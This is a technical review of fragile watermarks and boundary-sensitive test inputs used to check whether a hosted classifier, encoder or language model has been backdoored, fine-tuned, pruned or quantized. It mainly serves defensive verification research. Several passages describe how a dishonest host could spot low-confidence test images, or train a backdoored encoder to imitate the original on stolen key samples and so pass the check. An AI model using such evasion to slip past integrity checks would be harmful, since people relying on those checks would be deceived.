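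Newer models are trained with more repetition of their data. Ettinger and colleagues allowed up to seven copies of the best web pages in the Olmo 3 mix. The mix also contains 409 billion tokens of program code drawn from a pool of 137 billion, or about three visits per token, and 152 billion tokens of mathematical web pages drawn from a pool of 34 billion, or about four and a half. But seven visits allow at most three forgetting events, compared with a hundred for 200 visits, and Toneva and colleagues needed about 25 epochs for a reasonable ranking. Developers may get closer to 25 epochs as they run short of new text. *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) reports that a model trained repeatedly on a fixed set of text kept improving until about the sixteenth epoch.

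Language models forget texts that they have seen only once, but this can't be detected from a log of visits. Zuo and colleagues trained a model with 100 million parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text without repeats. Using saved copies of the model, they compared its prediction error on text it had recently seen with its error on text it had not yet seen. The advantage for seen text peaked after about 0.15 billion further tokens and mostly disappeared between 1 and 5 billion. This average over many texts describes gradual forgetting, but it doesn't identify particular texts on which the model's top choice keeps changing.

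To find those, the maker would have to retest old texts as training continued. Zuo and colleagues call tracking the error on every sample throughout training "computationally prohibitive". The main pre-training stage of Ettinger and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter model, on 5.5 trillion tokens, used about 977,000 hours of graphics-card time, worth $1.95 million at their price of $2 an hour. Making predictions without adjusting the weights takes roughly a third of the computation of training, so testing every text once more would cost about $650,000.

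### Models released with their data and checkpoints

A verifier doesn't need to test every text, though, and for some models it doesn't need the maker's help either. Ettinger and colleagues distinguish open-weight models, whose makers publish the final weights, from fully open ones such as Olmo 3, Apertus and Marin, whose makers also publish the training data. Ettinger and colleagues released every intermediate checkpoint of Olmo 3 (a checkpoint is a copy of the weights saved partway through training).

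With those checkpoints, a verifier can reconstruct a small log. It could run 10,000 passages of 500 tokens through 50 checkpoints of the 32-billion-parameter model and record the most likely next token at each position. That comes to 250 million tokens, which would cost about $30 at the same price and efficiency. Storage is a bigger burden, because each checkpoint takes about 64 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, or 3.2 terabytes for all 50. The verifier should favour late checkpoints, including those from fine-tuning after pre-training, because they are closest to the model a host would serve.

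The passages can come from outside the training set, because the verifier tests them itself instead of waiting for them to come up again in training. The checkpoints are therefore more useful to the verifier than the training data. They help a customer who pays a host to run Olmo 3 check whether the host has altered it. A customer of DeepSeek-V4 or Kimi K3 would need the makers to release checkpoints for those models too, and checkpoints can't help with a model that is available only through an interface.

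A company that fine-tunes an open model before sending it to a host is better placed to collect fragile samples, because it controls the last stage of training and has the data for it. Fine-tuning often repeats its examples. According to *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026), one stage of Olmo 3's fine-tuning made two passes over more than two million samples. Two passes are too few for a useful count, but the company could test a fixed set of prompts every few hundred steps and select those whose answers keep changing. These prompts would be fragile for the model it uploads, even if details of the original pre-training are unknown.

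### Fine-tuning a copy to see what flips

Anyone with the final weights can also run their own training process. The verifier records the original model's answers to a large set of inputs, fine-tunes a copy briefly, and keeps the inputs whose answers change. This method requires no checkpoints, original training data or cooperation from the model's maker.

Daga and Ramu (2026), in *Not All Forgetting Is Equal*, studied forgetting during fine-tuning, though not as a way to detect tampering. They fine-tuned two small pre-trained image classifiers, one convolutional network and one transformer, on 2,064 retinal scans and 11,788 photographs of birds. After every epoch they checked whether the classifier labelled each training image correctly. Between 55% and 77% of the images, depending on the classifier and the dataset, were never forgotten once learned. The experiments ran on a single, fairly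 modest graphics card.

Among images that a classifier forgot at least once, each one it currently classified correctly had a 2% to 5% chance of being misclassified after the next epoch. If tampering has the same effect as one more epoch of training, a verifier would need between 58 and 149 such images for a 95% chance of seeing a change. This is a rough comparison, since many of those epochs made very small adjustments and an attacker may change the weights more. Even so, it gives little reason to expect naturally forgotten images to flip as often as the crafted inputs that Hoque and colleagues tested, which flipped much more often.

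Another weakness is that inputs that flip under one alteration may not flip under another. Daga and Ramu repeated their runs with the same training images, changing only random elements such as the order of the batches. The rank correlation between two runs in how quickly the classifier forgot each image was only 0.37 to 0.59. An attacker with different data and a different aim could easily change a different set of answers. The verifier can reduce this risk by altering several copies in different ways and keeping the inputs that flip in most of them, but each copy requires more computation.

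Size is a further obstacle for language models. Kimi K3 has more than 100,000 times as many weights as either of Daga and Ramu's classifiers, and its weights take up 1.4 terabytes even at 4 bits each. Most customers could not fine-tune a model of that size. Quantizing a copy takes less computation because it involves no training, and Dutta and colleagues found that it also changes some answers. The verifier would still need enough hardware to run both the original and the quantized copy.

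A smaller model could stand in for the large one if both found the same examples difficult. Toneva and colleagues give some support for this. They ranked training images using an 18-layer network that took two hours to train, then used the ranking to remove 30% of the images for a larger network that took eight hours. The larger network performed almost as well as before, which shows that the two networks can do without the same easy images. But a verifier needs them to agree on the fragile images, and Daga and Ramu's evidence on that is discouraging. The correlation between their two types of network was 0.30 on the retinal scans and 0.19 on the birds.

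### Impractical or impossible

Forgetting events, as Toneva and colleagues counted them, are impossible to collect for texts that a model saw only once in training, because there was no second visit on which a right answer could become wrong. Collecting fragile samples in general is not impossible. A verifier with checkpoints can observe answers changing on any text, and a verifier with only the final weights can alter a copy of the model and observe which answers change.

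These methods are impractical for most outsiders. A customer who has only an interface to a closed model cannot use them. One who has the weights can, but the methods select inputs by how they behaved in earlier or altered versions of the model. Inputs need to be close to the decision boundary of the original model, which can be judged directly from that model's probabilities. Yin and colleagues therefore ignore the training history and adjust ordinary images until those probabilities are nearly even.

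## 2022 to 2023: making ordinary inputs fragile from the model's own predictions

Zhu and colleagues retrained a classifier to make its predictions on the trigger images uncertain, which altered the model they wanted to protect. Their variance term can also be used without changing the weights, if the verifier changes the images instead. Zhaoxia Yin, a co-author of that paper, tried this with other colleagues. In 2022 they trained a second network to generate images on which the classifier's predictions were uncertain. In 2023 they adjusted ordinary photographs to get the same effect.

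### Training a generator of triggers

In *Neural network fragile watermarking with no model performance degradation*, Yin, Yin and Zhang use a generator, a network that turns a list of random numbers into an image. They feed it 100 lists of 512 numbers each and pass the resulting images to the classifier. They compare the classifier's labels with a secret key, which assigns label i mod C to image i, as in the work of Zhu and colleagues. Then they adjust the generator to reduce the same kind of loss, L_cla + a · Var(P), where a weights the variance term.

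The classifier never changes, so it cannot lose accuracy. By contrast, when Yin, Yin and Zhang marked an 18-layer network with the retraining method, its accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 91.2% to 90.3%, a larger loss than Zhu and colleagues had reported.

Yin, Yin and Zhang trained some generators with only one of the two terms to find out what each does. In the example they print for L_cla alone, the classifier gives one class a probability of 0.998. With the variance term alone, it gives five classes between 0.182 and 0.216. With both terms, it gives 0.245 to the class in the key and about 0.147 to each of five others. The key therefore makes the trigger less fragile, because it forces one class ahead of the rest. The leading class's softmax input exceeds the next highest by ln(0.245/0.149) = 0.50 in the example with both terms, but by only 0.02 in the one with the variance term alone.

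The weight a has to be large. With a = 1, no trigger changed its label in 60 epochs of fine-tuning the last layers of the classifier. With a = 800, between 73% and 77% of the triggers flipped on average, and the results were similar for networks of 18, 50, 101 and 152 layers. Fewer flipped on a classifier with 100 classes, where the average was 32% even with a = 4,000. At least three of the 100 triggers still flipped in every epoch, which is enough to detect the change because any mismatch counts as tampering.

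The generator starts from random numbers, so the method uses no training data or photographs. However, its triggers are unrecognisable to a person, and a host could filter them out. In their survey, Gao and colleagues add that such generators are hard to train to a stable result.

### Evening out the predictions for a photograph

Yin and colleagues dropped both the generator and the key in 2023. They started from normal images and made even probabilities the only target. The probabilities of n classes always average 1/n, and the loss is

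D(p) = Σ_i (p_i − 1/n)² p_i

This is a variance in which each class counts in proportion to its own probability. The verifier builds the test as follows:

1. Take an image x from the training set, send it through the original model and calculate D from the probabilities.
2. Find out for each pixel whether making it brighter would raise or lower D.
3. Change every pixel by a tiny amount ε in the direction that lowers D.
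4. Repeat steps 1 to 3 on the changed image, 10,000 times in the experiments.
5. Store the finished image together with the label that the original model gives it.

To run the test, the verifier sends the stored images to the deployed model and compares labels. A single mismatch counts as tampering.

Step 3 in symbols is x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓD), where ∇ₓD is the gradient of D with respect to the pixels. Yin and colleagues print a plus sign instead of the minus in both the formula and the algorithm, which would raise D and make the classifier's prediction more certain. The mistake is probably only in the printed version, because their example does end with even probabilities. In that example, the classifier initially gives class 8 a high probability for a CIFAR-10 image. After 500 rounds the probability is split among classes 0, 1, 8 and 9, after 1,000 rounds among more classes, and by the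 end among all ten.

With ten classes, a prediction that puts all the probability on one class gives D = (1 − 0.1)² × 1 = 0.81. An even split between two classes gives 2 × (0.5 − 0.1)² × 0.5 = 0.16, and a uniform prediction gives 0. In general, if k of the n classes share all the probability equally, D = (1/k − 1/n)².

A two-way tie already lies on the decision boundary, but tying more classes can make tampering more likely to change the stored label. If tampering shifts the tied scores by independent random amounts of the same typical size, each of the k tied classes is equally likely to end up with the highest score, so the label changes with probability 1 − 1/k.

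| Classes that tie, out of ten | D | Chance that the label changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (certain) | 0.81 | close to 0 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 50% |
| 3 | 0.054 | 67% |
| 5 | 0.01 | 80% |
| 10 (uniform) | 0 | 90% |

These chances assume exact ties, which a low D does not guarantee. If the top class has a probability of 0.12 and the other nine share the rest equally, D is about 0.00005, far below its value for a certain prediction. The top class still leads by 0.2 in the scores, and a small change to the weights may not overturn that. The verifier needs a small gap between the best and second-best classes, which D measures only indirectly.

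### How often the fragile images flipped

Yin and colleagues tested four classifiers on handwritten digits (MNIST), small photographs in 10 and 100 classes (CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100), and somewhat larger photographs in 200 classes (TinyImageNet). They altered each classifier in two ways. One was further training on ordinary training images, which they considered a stricter test than training on poisoned ones. The other was adding Gaussian noise to all the weights. They compared 100 fragile images with 100 images of random noise, 100 triggers from the 2022 generator and all 10,000 ordinary test images.

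The table gives the average flip rates in percent for the gentlest version of each alteration. Fine-tuning used a learning rate (the size of the training steps) of 0.00001. The noise had a standard deviation of 0.0001, except for CIFAR-100, where the smallest value tested was 0.001.

| Classifier | Alteration | Ordinary images | Random noise images | 2022 generator | Fragile images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
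| MNIST, ResNet-18 | Fine-tuning | 0.06 | 0 | 38 | 74 |
| | Weight noise | 0.00 | 0 | 0 | 82 |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-50 | Fine-tuning | 1.21 | 3 | 21 | 75 |
| | Weight noise | 0.05 | 0 | 2 | 70 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 | Fine-tuning | 4.91 | 3 | 19 | 83 |
| | Weight noise | 2.12 | 4 | 1 | 56 |
| TinyImageNet, VGG-19 | Fine-tuning | 2.90 | 0 | 12 | 50 |
| | Weight noise | 1.47 | 0 | 5 | 22 |

The method performs worst in the last row, but the gain is still large. If images flip independently, a verifier needs 13 fragile images for a 95% chance of seeing at least one change, since 1 − 0.78¹³ is just over 0.95. The same chance would take 59 triggers from the 2022 generator or 203 ordinary images. The 22% rate comes from only 100 images, so sampling error alone could put the true rate anywhere from about 14% (20 queries) to 30% (9 queries). Images tuned on the same model may also miss the same alterations,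 so 13 could be too few.

On CIFAR-10, raising the learning rate a hundredfold increased the fragile images' flip rate only from 75% to 80%. Near-exact ties would produce this pattern, because the label would then depend on which way the scores move and hardly at all on how far. In the noise tests on TinyImageNet, however, the flip rate dropped from 94% to 76% and then 22% as the standard deviation of the noise fell from 0.001 to 0.0005 and then 0.0001. An exact two-way tie would flip half the time under any amount of noise, so a rate of 22% means that most of these images were too far from a tie for the smallest noise to flip them.

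In several tests, predicted labels changed less often for random noise images than for ordinary ones when the model was altered, so an odd-looking image is not necessarily fragile. A classifier can have high confidence in its label for an image that means nothing to a person.

### What the host can see

Yin and colleagues measured how much they had changed the images by the peak signal-to-noise ratio, which compares the largest possible pixel value with the typical change on a logarithmic scale. Their example images scored 25 decibels for MNIST, 39 for CIFAR and 55 for TinyImageNet, which correspond to typical changes of about 14, 3 and 0.5 per pixel on the usual scale of 0 to 255. The changes are easy to see on the MNIST digits, look like faint noise on the CIFAR photographs, and are almost invisible on the TinyImageNet ones. He and colleagues explicitly limited how far an image could move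 from the original, whereas Yin and colleagues set no limit and relied on small steps.

A typical change is half a unit, but ordinary image files store whole numbers. Rounding each pixel introduces an error of about 0.3 units, more than half the size of the change. A verifier who has to upload files should therefore round the images before recording the original model's labels. This prevents false alarms from rounding, but it may leave the images further from a tie. Yin and colleagues do not report flip rates for rounded images.

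A host could also detect the test images from the model's probabilities, which it can read even if it returns only a label. A well-trained ten-class classifier rarely gives its top class a probability below 0.15, so the host could flag inputs whose top probability is that low, however good the image quality. The verifier could stop the search at a two-way tie, which is more common among real photographs, but the test would be somewhat less sensitive.

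### Which access the method needs

Yin and colleagues call their method of building the test "decision-based black-box". The term comes from research on adversarial examples, which are images changed slightly to fool a classifier. *Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) used it for attacks that rely only on the final label. In that paper, score-based attacks use probabilities, and gradient-based attacks use the gradient of the loss with respect to the input. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) still separates scores from labels in the same way.

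Taken literally, the 2023 method is gradient-based by these definitions, because the exact value of ∇ₓD is calculated by backpropagating through the classifier. It is not decision-based, because D cannot be calculated from labels. The 2022 method also needs gradient information. Yin, Yin and Zhang write that they only need to query the classifier, but adjusting the generator depends on knowing how the loss changes with each pixel, and they describe no way to estimate that from queries.

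Such estimates are possible. Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information*, add a faint random pattern u to the image, then subtract the same pattern, and query the model both times. If the loss is higher with the pattern added, the gradient points partly along u. Averaging over m random patterns of strength σ gives, for the loss D,

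∇ₓD ≈ (1 / 2mσ) Σ_j [D(x + σu_j) − D(x − σu_j)] u_j

This substitution makes the 2023 method score-based, so a verifier could build the test from probabilities alone. If the verifier kept the 10,000 steps, with 25 patterns per step, each image would take 500,000 queries. That would cost $1,200 at the $2.40 per thousand that Ilyas and colleagues quoted for one commercial image service. Larger steps should greatly reduce the number of queries. Ilyas and colleagues needed a median of 11,550 queries to make a large image classifier give a chosen wrong answer, although pushing an image into one class is a different task from balancing it between many. When they could see only the top label, they needed 2.7 million. Brendel and colleagues also point out that randomness inside a model severely disrupts the gradient estimate.

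An owner who holds the weights can calculate the gradient directly and doesn't need the score-based version. That version would help somebody who can query a trusted original but may not hold a copy, such as an outside auditor. Yin and colleagues give another reason to avoid using the weights, which is that repeatedly making new test images could expose them and let attackers craft adversarial examples. But attackers need only the gradient with respect to the input, and Ilyas and colleagues show that it can be estimated from probabilities alone. Withholding the weights therefore makes such attacks harder but doesn't prevent them.

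The labels are also unsettled for FTG, a related score-based method that Yin and other colleagues published in the *Journal of Information and Intelligence*. The survey by Gao and colleagues, which Yin co-wrote, describes FTG as a search for inputs to which the model gives every class the same probability, yet lists it among the methods that need white-box access to build the test. The survey also notes that equal probabilities become hard to reach when there are many classes.

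### A second test, with more classes and more kinds of tampering

The 2023 experiments included no backdoor, pruning or quantization. Gao, Tang and colleagues (2024) tested the method against some of these changes in *Fragile Model Watermark for integrity protection*, where they used it as a baseline for a new method. Yin co-wrote this paper too, so it is not an independent check, but its authors had no reason to make the older method look good. They built 150 fragile images for each of three classifiers. The table gives the flip rate in percent for those images, then for ordinary images.

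| Classifier | Classes | Backdoor | Fine-tuning at 0.00001 | 8-bit quantization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 10 | 62.5 / 0.9 | 31.2 / 12.7 | 28.7 / 0.7 |
| Traffic signs, VGG-16 | 43 | 46.5 / 0.0 | 47.3 / 0.0 | 59.3 / 0.0 |
| Flowers, ResNet-152 | 102 | 27.5 / 3.2 | 13.8 / 12.0 | 33.3 / 0.7 |

The method detects backdoors and quantization far better than ordinary images, which supports the claim that it works for kinds of tampering it was not designed to detect. The advantage nearly disappears for the fine-tuned flower classifier, where a verifier would need 21 fragile images or 24 ordinary ones for a 95% chance of detection.

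The fine-tuning result for CIFAR-10 is also well below the 75% that Yin and colleagues reported at the same learning rate. The two experiments used different networks and different values of ε, 0.001 here and 0.00001 in the original. Every pixel moves by ε in every round, however small the gradient, so a larger ε limits how close an image can settle to a tie. The step here was a hundred times larger, which may well explain part of the difference.

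Gao, Tang and colleagues attribute the weaker results to the number of classes. After 1,000 rounds, they measured how unevenly each classifier scored the classes by dividing the standard deviation of the scores by their mean. They got 0.07 with 10 classes, 4.46 with 43 and 41.95 with 102. This measure exaggerates the trend if the scores average close to zero, as they can when some are negative. The flip rates are better evidence, but they are mixed. They fall steadily with the number of classes for backdoors but not for quantization, and in the 2023 experiments the 100-class classifier had the highest flip rates after fine-tuning. A verifier also doesn't need a perfect tie among 100 classes, since an input exactly tied among 20 would already flip 95% of the time if the shifts are random.

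Their other explanation is that optimising D makes the model undecided about an image but doesn't make the image activate the network strongly. This was also true of the dim image (0.20, 0.19) in the two-weight classifier, which was as close to the boundary as the bright one but barely moved when the weight changed. Gao, Tang and colleagues therefore also maximise the final scores while keeping them nearly equal, and use images in pairs, one on each side of the boundary. After the backdoor was added, at least one image in a pair flipped in 92.6% to 99.6% of cases, compared with 47.6% to 86.1% for random pairs of the older images.

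Some of their results suggest a risk of false alarms. When they fine-tuned the CIFAR-10 classifier with a learning rate of 10⁻¹⁰, the labels of 19.7% of the older method's images still changed. A 32-bit weight of 0.01 can change only in steps of about 10⁻⁹, so most weights could not have changed. The label changes may have come from running averages that the network updates during training, which would count as a real change to the model. They may also have come from tiny variations in the arithmetic, which could occur in an intact model on another processor. Neither paper reports testing the images on an unaltered copy on different hardware. Under the rule that one mismatch proves tampering, a single unstable image could lead a verifier to accuse an honest host. A verifier can guard against this by querying a trusted copy several times, on more than one machine if possible, and discarding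 any image whose label varies.

### What has to come from the maker

Yin and colleagues start from training images, but D uses neither the correct label nor the training set, so the method can do without the training set as well as the training log. A photograph from any source should work, provided that the model accepts it and the search can bring it to a tie. They did not test this, but Gao, Tang and colleagues start their search from random pixels, which suggests that the starting image is not critical for sensitivity. It matters more for disguise, because the finished image should look like something a customer would send.

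This method needs a trusted original. Like the earlier fingerprints and watermarks, fragile images built from a downloaded copy cannot reveal a backdoor that was already in it. To catch one, the maker has to build the images from its own copy and send them to the user by a separate route. Those images no longer apply once the user fine-tunes the model.

Yin and colleagues present the method as protection for foundation models, the large pre-trained models that companies adapt to many tasks, but the networks they tested are much smaller. ResNet-18 has about 12 million weights, and none of the four classifiers distinguishes more than 200 classes. The formula does not depend on model size, but each round runs the model forwards and backwards once. On a single consumer graphics card, 10,000 rounds for one TinyImageNet image took about 160 seconds, and a larger model would take longer.

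### Encoders that return vectors instead of classes

D is undefined for a model without classes. Many pre-trained image models are encoders, which learn from unlabelled images and return a feature vector rather than a class. The vector is a list of perhaps 2,048 numbers that another program can use to classify or search images. Robinette and colleagues later handled a similar lack of labels by training a recognisable output into the network. *SSL-Auth* (Li, Yin and colleagues, 2023) leaves the encoder unchanged and compares its vectors.

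A trusted third party stores 100 images, called key samples, and can query the original encoder. When a customer asks for a check, the third party sends the images, the customer runs them through the deployed encoder and returns the vectors, and the third party calculates the cosine similarity of each pair:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

This equals 1 when two vectors point in the same direction. Li and colleagues accept any value above 0.995, to allow for rounding when the customer uploads the numbers. The encoder passes only if all 100 images exceed this threshold.

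The verifier does not need to search for special images, because an encoder has no decision boundary to find and its output vector shows small changes directly. Li and colleagues test an encoder trained on CIFAR-10 with key samples from ImageNet, a larger collection of photographs, and an encoder trained on ImageNet with key samples from CIFAR-10. When they pruned the CIFAR-10 encoder, its vectors changed little for images like those it had trained on and more for unfamiliar ones. An attacker who tries to preserve the encoder's behaviour on its training images is also less likely to preserve it on others. To choose unfamiliar images, the verifier needs only a rough idea of what the training data looked like.

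After fine-tuning, none of the 100 images passed for either of the two encoders tested. None passed after a backdoor attack either, and the average similarity fell to between 0.22 and 0.29 for the ImageNet encoder and to about 0.74 for the CIFAR-10 one. Light pruning was harder to detect. When Li and colleagues set the smallest 10% of the weights in each layer to zero, all 100 images passed for the CIFAR-10 encoder and 99 passed for the ImageNet one. Cosine similarity also ignores the length of a vector, so if an attacker only multiplied every output by 0.98, the similarity would still be exactly 1, although comparing the output values directly would reveal the change.

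Li and colleagues also considered an attacker who obtains the key samples and trains the backdoored encoder to imitate the original's vectors for them. All 100 images then passed. To counter this, they trained a generator to turn each vector into a picture that looks unlike the key samples, which exaggerates small differences between vectors. The third party compares the pictures from the original and the tested encoder for structure, contrast and brightness, again with a threshold of 99.5%. The disguised encoders scored 98.2% and 97.3%, and none of their images passed.

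The generator also exaggerates harmless differences. When Li and colleagues rounded the vectors of an intact CIFAR-10 encoder to two decimal places, the pictures matched by only 94.5% and the encoder failed. With three decimals it passed. A verifier may not need the generator, because with three decimals the plain cosine similarity was 99.997% for the intact encoder and 99.92% for the disguised one. A threshold of 99.99% would have separated the two, and rounding the stored vectors the same way before comparing would allow a stricter threshold.

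## 2021 to 2025: test inputs on decision boundaries when only the label is returned

Yin and colleagues adjusted images until a classifier assigned equal probability to every class. Other researchers describe much the same aim geometrically, as a search for points on the decision boundary, where a slight movement of the boundary changes the label. With this description, a verifier can choose how many classes meet at each point and how steeply the scores change around it.

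### Where classes meet

Every possible image is a point in a space with one coordinate for each pixel value. A classifier divides this space into regions, one or more for each label, and the decision boundary is where the regions meet. A tie between K classes imposes K − 1 equations on the coordinates. A flat map has only two coordinates, so three countries usually meet only at isolated points. A CIFAR-10 photograph has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, or 3,072 coordinates, so even a ten-way tie normally leaves 3,063 dimensions free. This helps to explain why a search can often reach such a tie by changing a photograph only slightly.

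*AID* (Aramoon, Chen and Qu, 2021) detected eight kinds of tampering, including backdoors, poisoning and compression, with no false alarms. It used at most four test inputs, which it calls "edge-points", and only the top-1 label from the deployed model. *Intersecting-Boundary-Sensitive Fingerprinting for Tampering Detection of DNN Models* (Bai, He and colleagues, 2024) explains that AID reduces the variance of the classes' scores, whereas Yin and colleagues reduced the variance of the probabilities. The difference matters when the model starts out confident. For example, if one of two classes scores 20 and the other 0, raising the first score to 22 increases the variance of the scores from 100 to 121, but leaves that class's probability at almost exactly 1, so the probabilities give the search hardly any slope to follow.

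### Searching a compressed space

He and colleagues found their sensitive images by taking small steps uphill, which can end at a local peak. In *Detection of Compromised Models Using Bayesian Optimization*, Kuttichira, Gupta and colleagues (2019) searched more widely for the same kind of image. They train a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks that compresses an image into a short list of numbers, called a latent code, and rebuilds an image from it. They then search over latent codes instead of pixels. They returned to the subject in a 2022 journal article.

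Bayesian optimisation first calculates the objective at a few points. It then fits a statistical estimate of the objective everywhere else, with its uncertainty, and tries a point where the estimate is high or very uncertain. It needs the objective's value at each point it tries, but not its slope. The code that Kuttichira and colleagues released requires the verifier to have both the original model and its training data to build the test.

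*Neural-BO* (2023) uses a neural network to make the estimate. The experiment shrank images from 28 × 28 pixels to 7 × 7, searched over the 49 remaining values, and enlarged the results to the original size. Eight such images detected nearly 90% of 1,000 tampered models. If each image missed tampered models independently of the others, each would have detected about 25%. The enlarged images would look blocky, so a host might notice them.

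### PublicCheck: changing an image until its label flips

*PublicCheck* (Wang, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2022) presents a test for customers and brokers who never see the weights. The developer gives the original model to a trusted server, which makes the test inputs and supplies them to anyone who wants to check the deployed copy. The server needs a large supply because each user should get fresh inputs, so that a host can't save the right answers and replay them.

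The server also starts with an autoencoder, and builds each input as follows:

1. Compress a reference image into a latent code.
2. Add noise to a part of the code that controls a visible property, such as shape or texture. Rebuild the image, send it to the original model, and find the smallest noise that changes the label.
3. Draw new noise values around that amount, with a standard deviation of 0.05 in the experiments, and rebuild an image from each. Some of these images keep the old label and others get a new one.
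4. Discard images that look too different from about ten reference images of the class the model now assigns. Choose one of the rest at random and store it with its label.

A simple search can do step 2 with labels alone. If the model answers "cat" without noise and "dog" at a noise level of 1, the verifier tries 0.5, then 0.25 or 0.75 depending on the answer. Ten halvings locate the change to within a thousandth. Wang and colleagues mention a greedy search as an option, but their main method minimises a loss:

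L = max(0, log p_y − max_{c≠y} log p_c)

Here p_y is the probability of the original label, so L falls to zero when another class becomes equally probable. They estimate the slope of L by trying random changes to the noise, much as Ilyas and colleagues do with pixels, and usually need fewer than 100 rounds. They call this black-box because it uses only the model's outputs. But the loss needs probabilities, so building the test inputs this way is grey-box, although running the test takes only labels.

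Wang and colleagues tested classifiers of handwritten digits, CIFAR photographs and faces. They altered each classifier by adding three kinds of backdoor and by pruning between 15% and 24% of the weights, which changed accuracy by less than 2%. With five inputs, they detected every alteration. With two, they detected the backdoors at least 93% of the time on digits and 97.9% on CIFAR-10.

Single inputs were less reliable. On CIFAR-10, one input detected a backdoor 76% of the time and pruning 57% of the time. On CIFAR-100, the rates were above 88% for a backdoor and above 90% for pruning. Wang and colleagues attribute these higher rates to the more complicated boundary between 100 classes. If inputs missed changes independently, two would have detected pruning on CIFAR-10 about 82% of the time, but the reported rate is 98%. The five-input results may therefore depend on how well these particular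 inputs complemented each other.

Bai, He and colleagues point out that changing a latent code alters what the picture shows. In one of their ImageNet examples, PublicCheck visibly distorted a wolf's eye. They also see little practical use for building a test without the weights, because the owner has them and can give finished test inputs to a third party. If a verifier builds the test by querying a model, somebody may have already altered that model. This is a good reason for the owner to build the test whenever it can. If a supplier won't do so, a broker can still use PublicCheck, provided it trusts the server's copy.

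### IBSF: tying more than two classes

PublicCheck finds a boundary between two classes. Bai, He and colleagues place images where K classes meet. They call the method IBSF, for intersecting-boundary-sensitive fingerprinting. It starts from an ordinary image x, takes the K classes to which the original model gives the highest probabilities, and solves

maximise −Σ p_i log p_i over those K classes, subject to ‖Δx‖ ≤ ε

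Δx is the change to the image and ε limits its size. The sum is a partial entropy because it leaves out all the other classes. The verifier calculates how each pixel affects the sum, changes the image slightly to increase it, trims the change if it exceeds ε, and repeats. This requires white-box access to the original model, but running the test requires only labels.

The method should give each of the K classes a probability of 1/K, but the formula does this only when K is at least 3. With natural logarithms, the term −p log p rises until p = 1/e, about 0.368, and then falls. Two classes can both reach this peak, leaving 0.264 for the remaining classes. The partial entropy is then 0.736, compared with 0.693 when each of the two has 0.5, so the search leads to 0.368 each. Three classes cannot all reach the peak, because their probabilities would add up to 1.104. Each term is still rising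 at p = 1/3, so the partial entropy is highest when the three classes share all the probability equally. The same holds for any larger K.

The exception at K = 2 does little harm. The two chosen classes still tie for first place at 0.368 each, because a third class could get at most the remaining probability of 0.264. Its score would then be only 0.33 below theirs, so a moderate change to the weights could put it ahead of both.

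### Why more ties help

Bai, He and colleagues offer a proof that sensitivity increases with K, the number of tied classes. They measure sensitivity by the cross-entropy −Σ q_i log p_i, where p is the prediction before tampering and q the prediction after it. They assume that tampering is equally likely to move the boundary in any direction, so that each q_i equals p_i on average. The expected cross-entropy is then the entropy of p, which is log K for an even K-way tie. But without tampering, q equals p and the cross-entropy is also log K. The proof therefore shows that the original model's prediction is more uncertain when more classes tie, not that tampering changes its label more often.

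Counting labels gives a better argument, which also applies to the images of Yin and colleagues. If a small change to the weights shifts the K tied scores symmetrically, the label changes with probability 1 − 1/K. Most of the gain from tying more classes therefore comes from the first few.

*SDBF* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2025) later tested IBSF on an ImageNet classifier with 1,000 classes, so its results can be used to check this argument. The table shows the percentage of the time that one input detected each of two kinds of tampering. The fine-tuning was mild, changing only the last layer at a learning rate of 0.00001.

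| Classes tied (K) | Expected from 1 − 1/K | Last layer fine-tuned | Backdoor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50.0 | 56.3 | 84.9 |
| 4 | 75.0 | 68.9 | 88.2 |
| 6 | 83.3 | 79.4 | 90.3 |
| 8 | 87.5 | 86.6 | 90.9 |
| 10 | 90.0 | 88.7 | 91.2 |

The rates for fine-tuning stay within seven percentage points of the formula, and within two for the largest ties. For the backdoor, the rate is well above 50% even with only two tied classes, possibly because a larger change to the weights lets some of the other 998 classes score higher than both. Adding more classes to the tie therefore helps most when the tampering is slight.

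### How IBSF performed

Bai, He and colleagues ran their own experiments on classifiers for CIFAR-10, traffic signs and ImageNet. They altered each classifier in six ways: two kinds of backdoor, pruning 20% of the network, flipping the most damaging bit in the weights, fine-tuning on one randomly mislabelled training image, and fine-tuning only the last layer to change the label of one chosen image. They made ten altered models for each, whereas He and colleagues had described only one, and ran 100 tests on every model with inputs drawn from a pool of 1,000.

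The two alterations based on a single image were the hardest to detect. For a change to one chosen label on CIFAR-10, one input detected the tampering 35.7% of the time at K = 2 and 65.2% at K = 10, both well below the formula's rates. The images may have been slightly off an exact tie, or this kind of tampering may not shift the scores symmetrically. Even so, one input at K = 10 detected these alterations 132% more often than PublicCheck did on CIFAR-10, 89% more often on traffic signs and 47% more often on ImageNet.

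With five inputs and a large enough K, IBSF detected every alteration in every test. This result is plausible, because if each input detects an alteration 65.2% of the time and misses are independent, five inputs would detect it 99.5% of the time. The sensitive images of He and colleagues did slightly better than IBSF in only one kind of test, detecting a Trojan backdoor with a single input when IBSF tied two classes. This attack changes the last layer heavily, and He and colleagues calculate sensitivity for that layer.

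A verifier may prefer inputs that tie only some of the classes, because spreading the inputs over several combinations of classes makes them harder for an attacker to prepare for. A ten-class model has 210 combinations of four classes but only one of all ten. Bai, He and colleagues simulated an attacker who had 1,000 IBSF inputs and trained the altered model to answer all of them correctly. Those inputs then detected nothing, but the detection rate of the verifier's own inputs, made from different photographs, fell by only about 10%.

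IBSF also takes less computation than the older methods. On one consumer graphics card, IBSF took 8.4 seconds and 3.4 gigabytes of memory to generate one test image for a vision transformer with 306.5 million weights. PublicCheck took 18.1 seconds, and the method of He and colleagues took 193.2 seconds and 14.2 gigabytes. The transformer was used only for these measurements, not in the detection tests.

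### MiSentry: practising on altered copies

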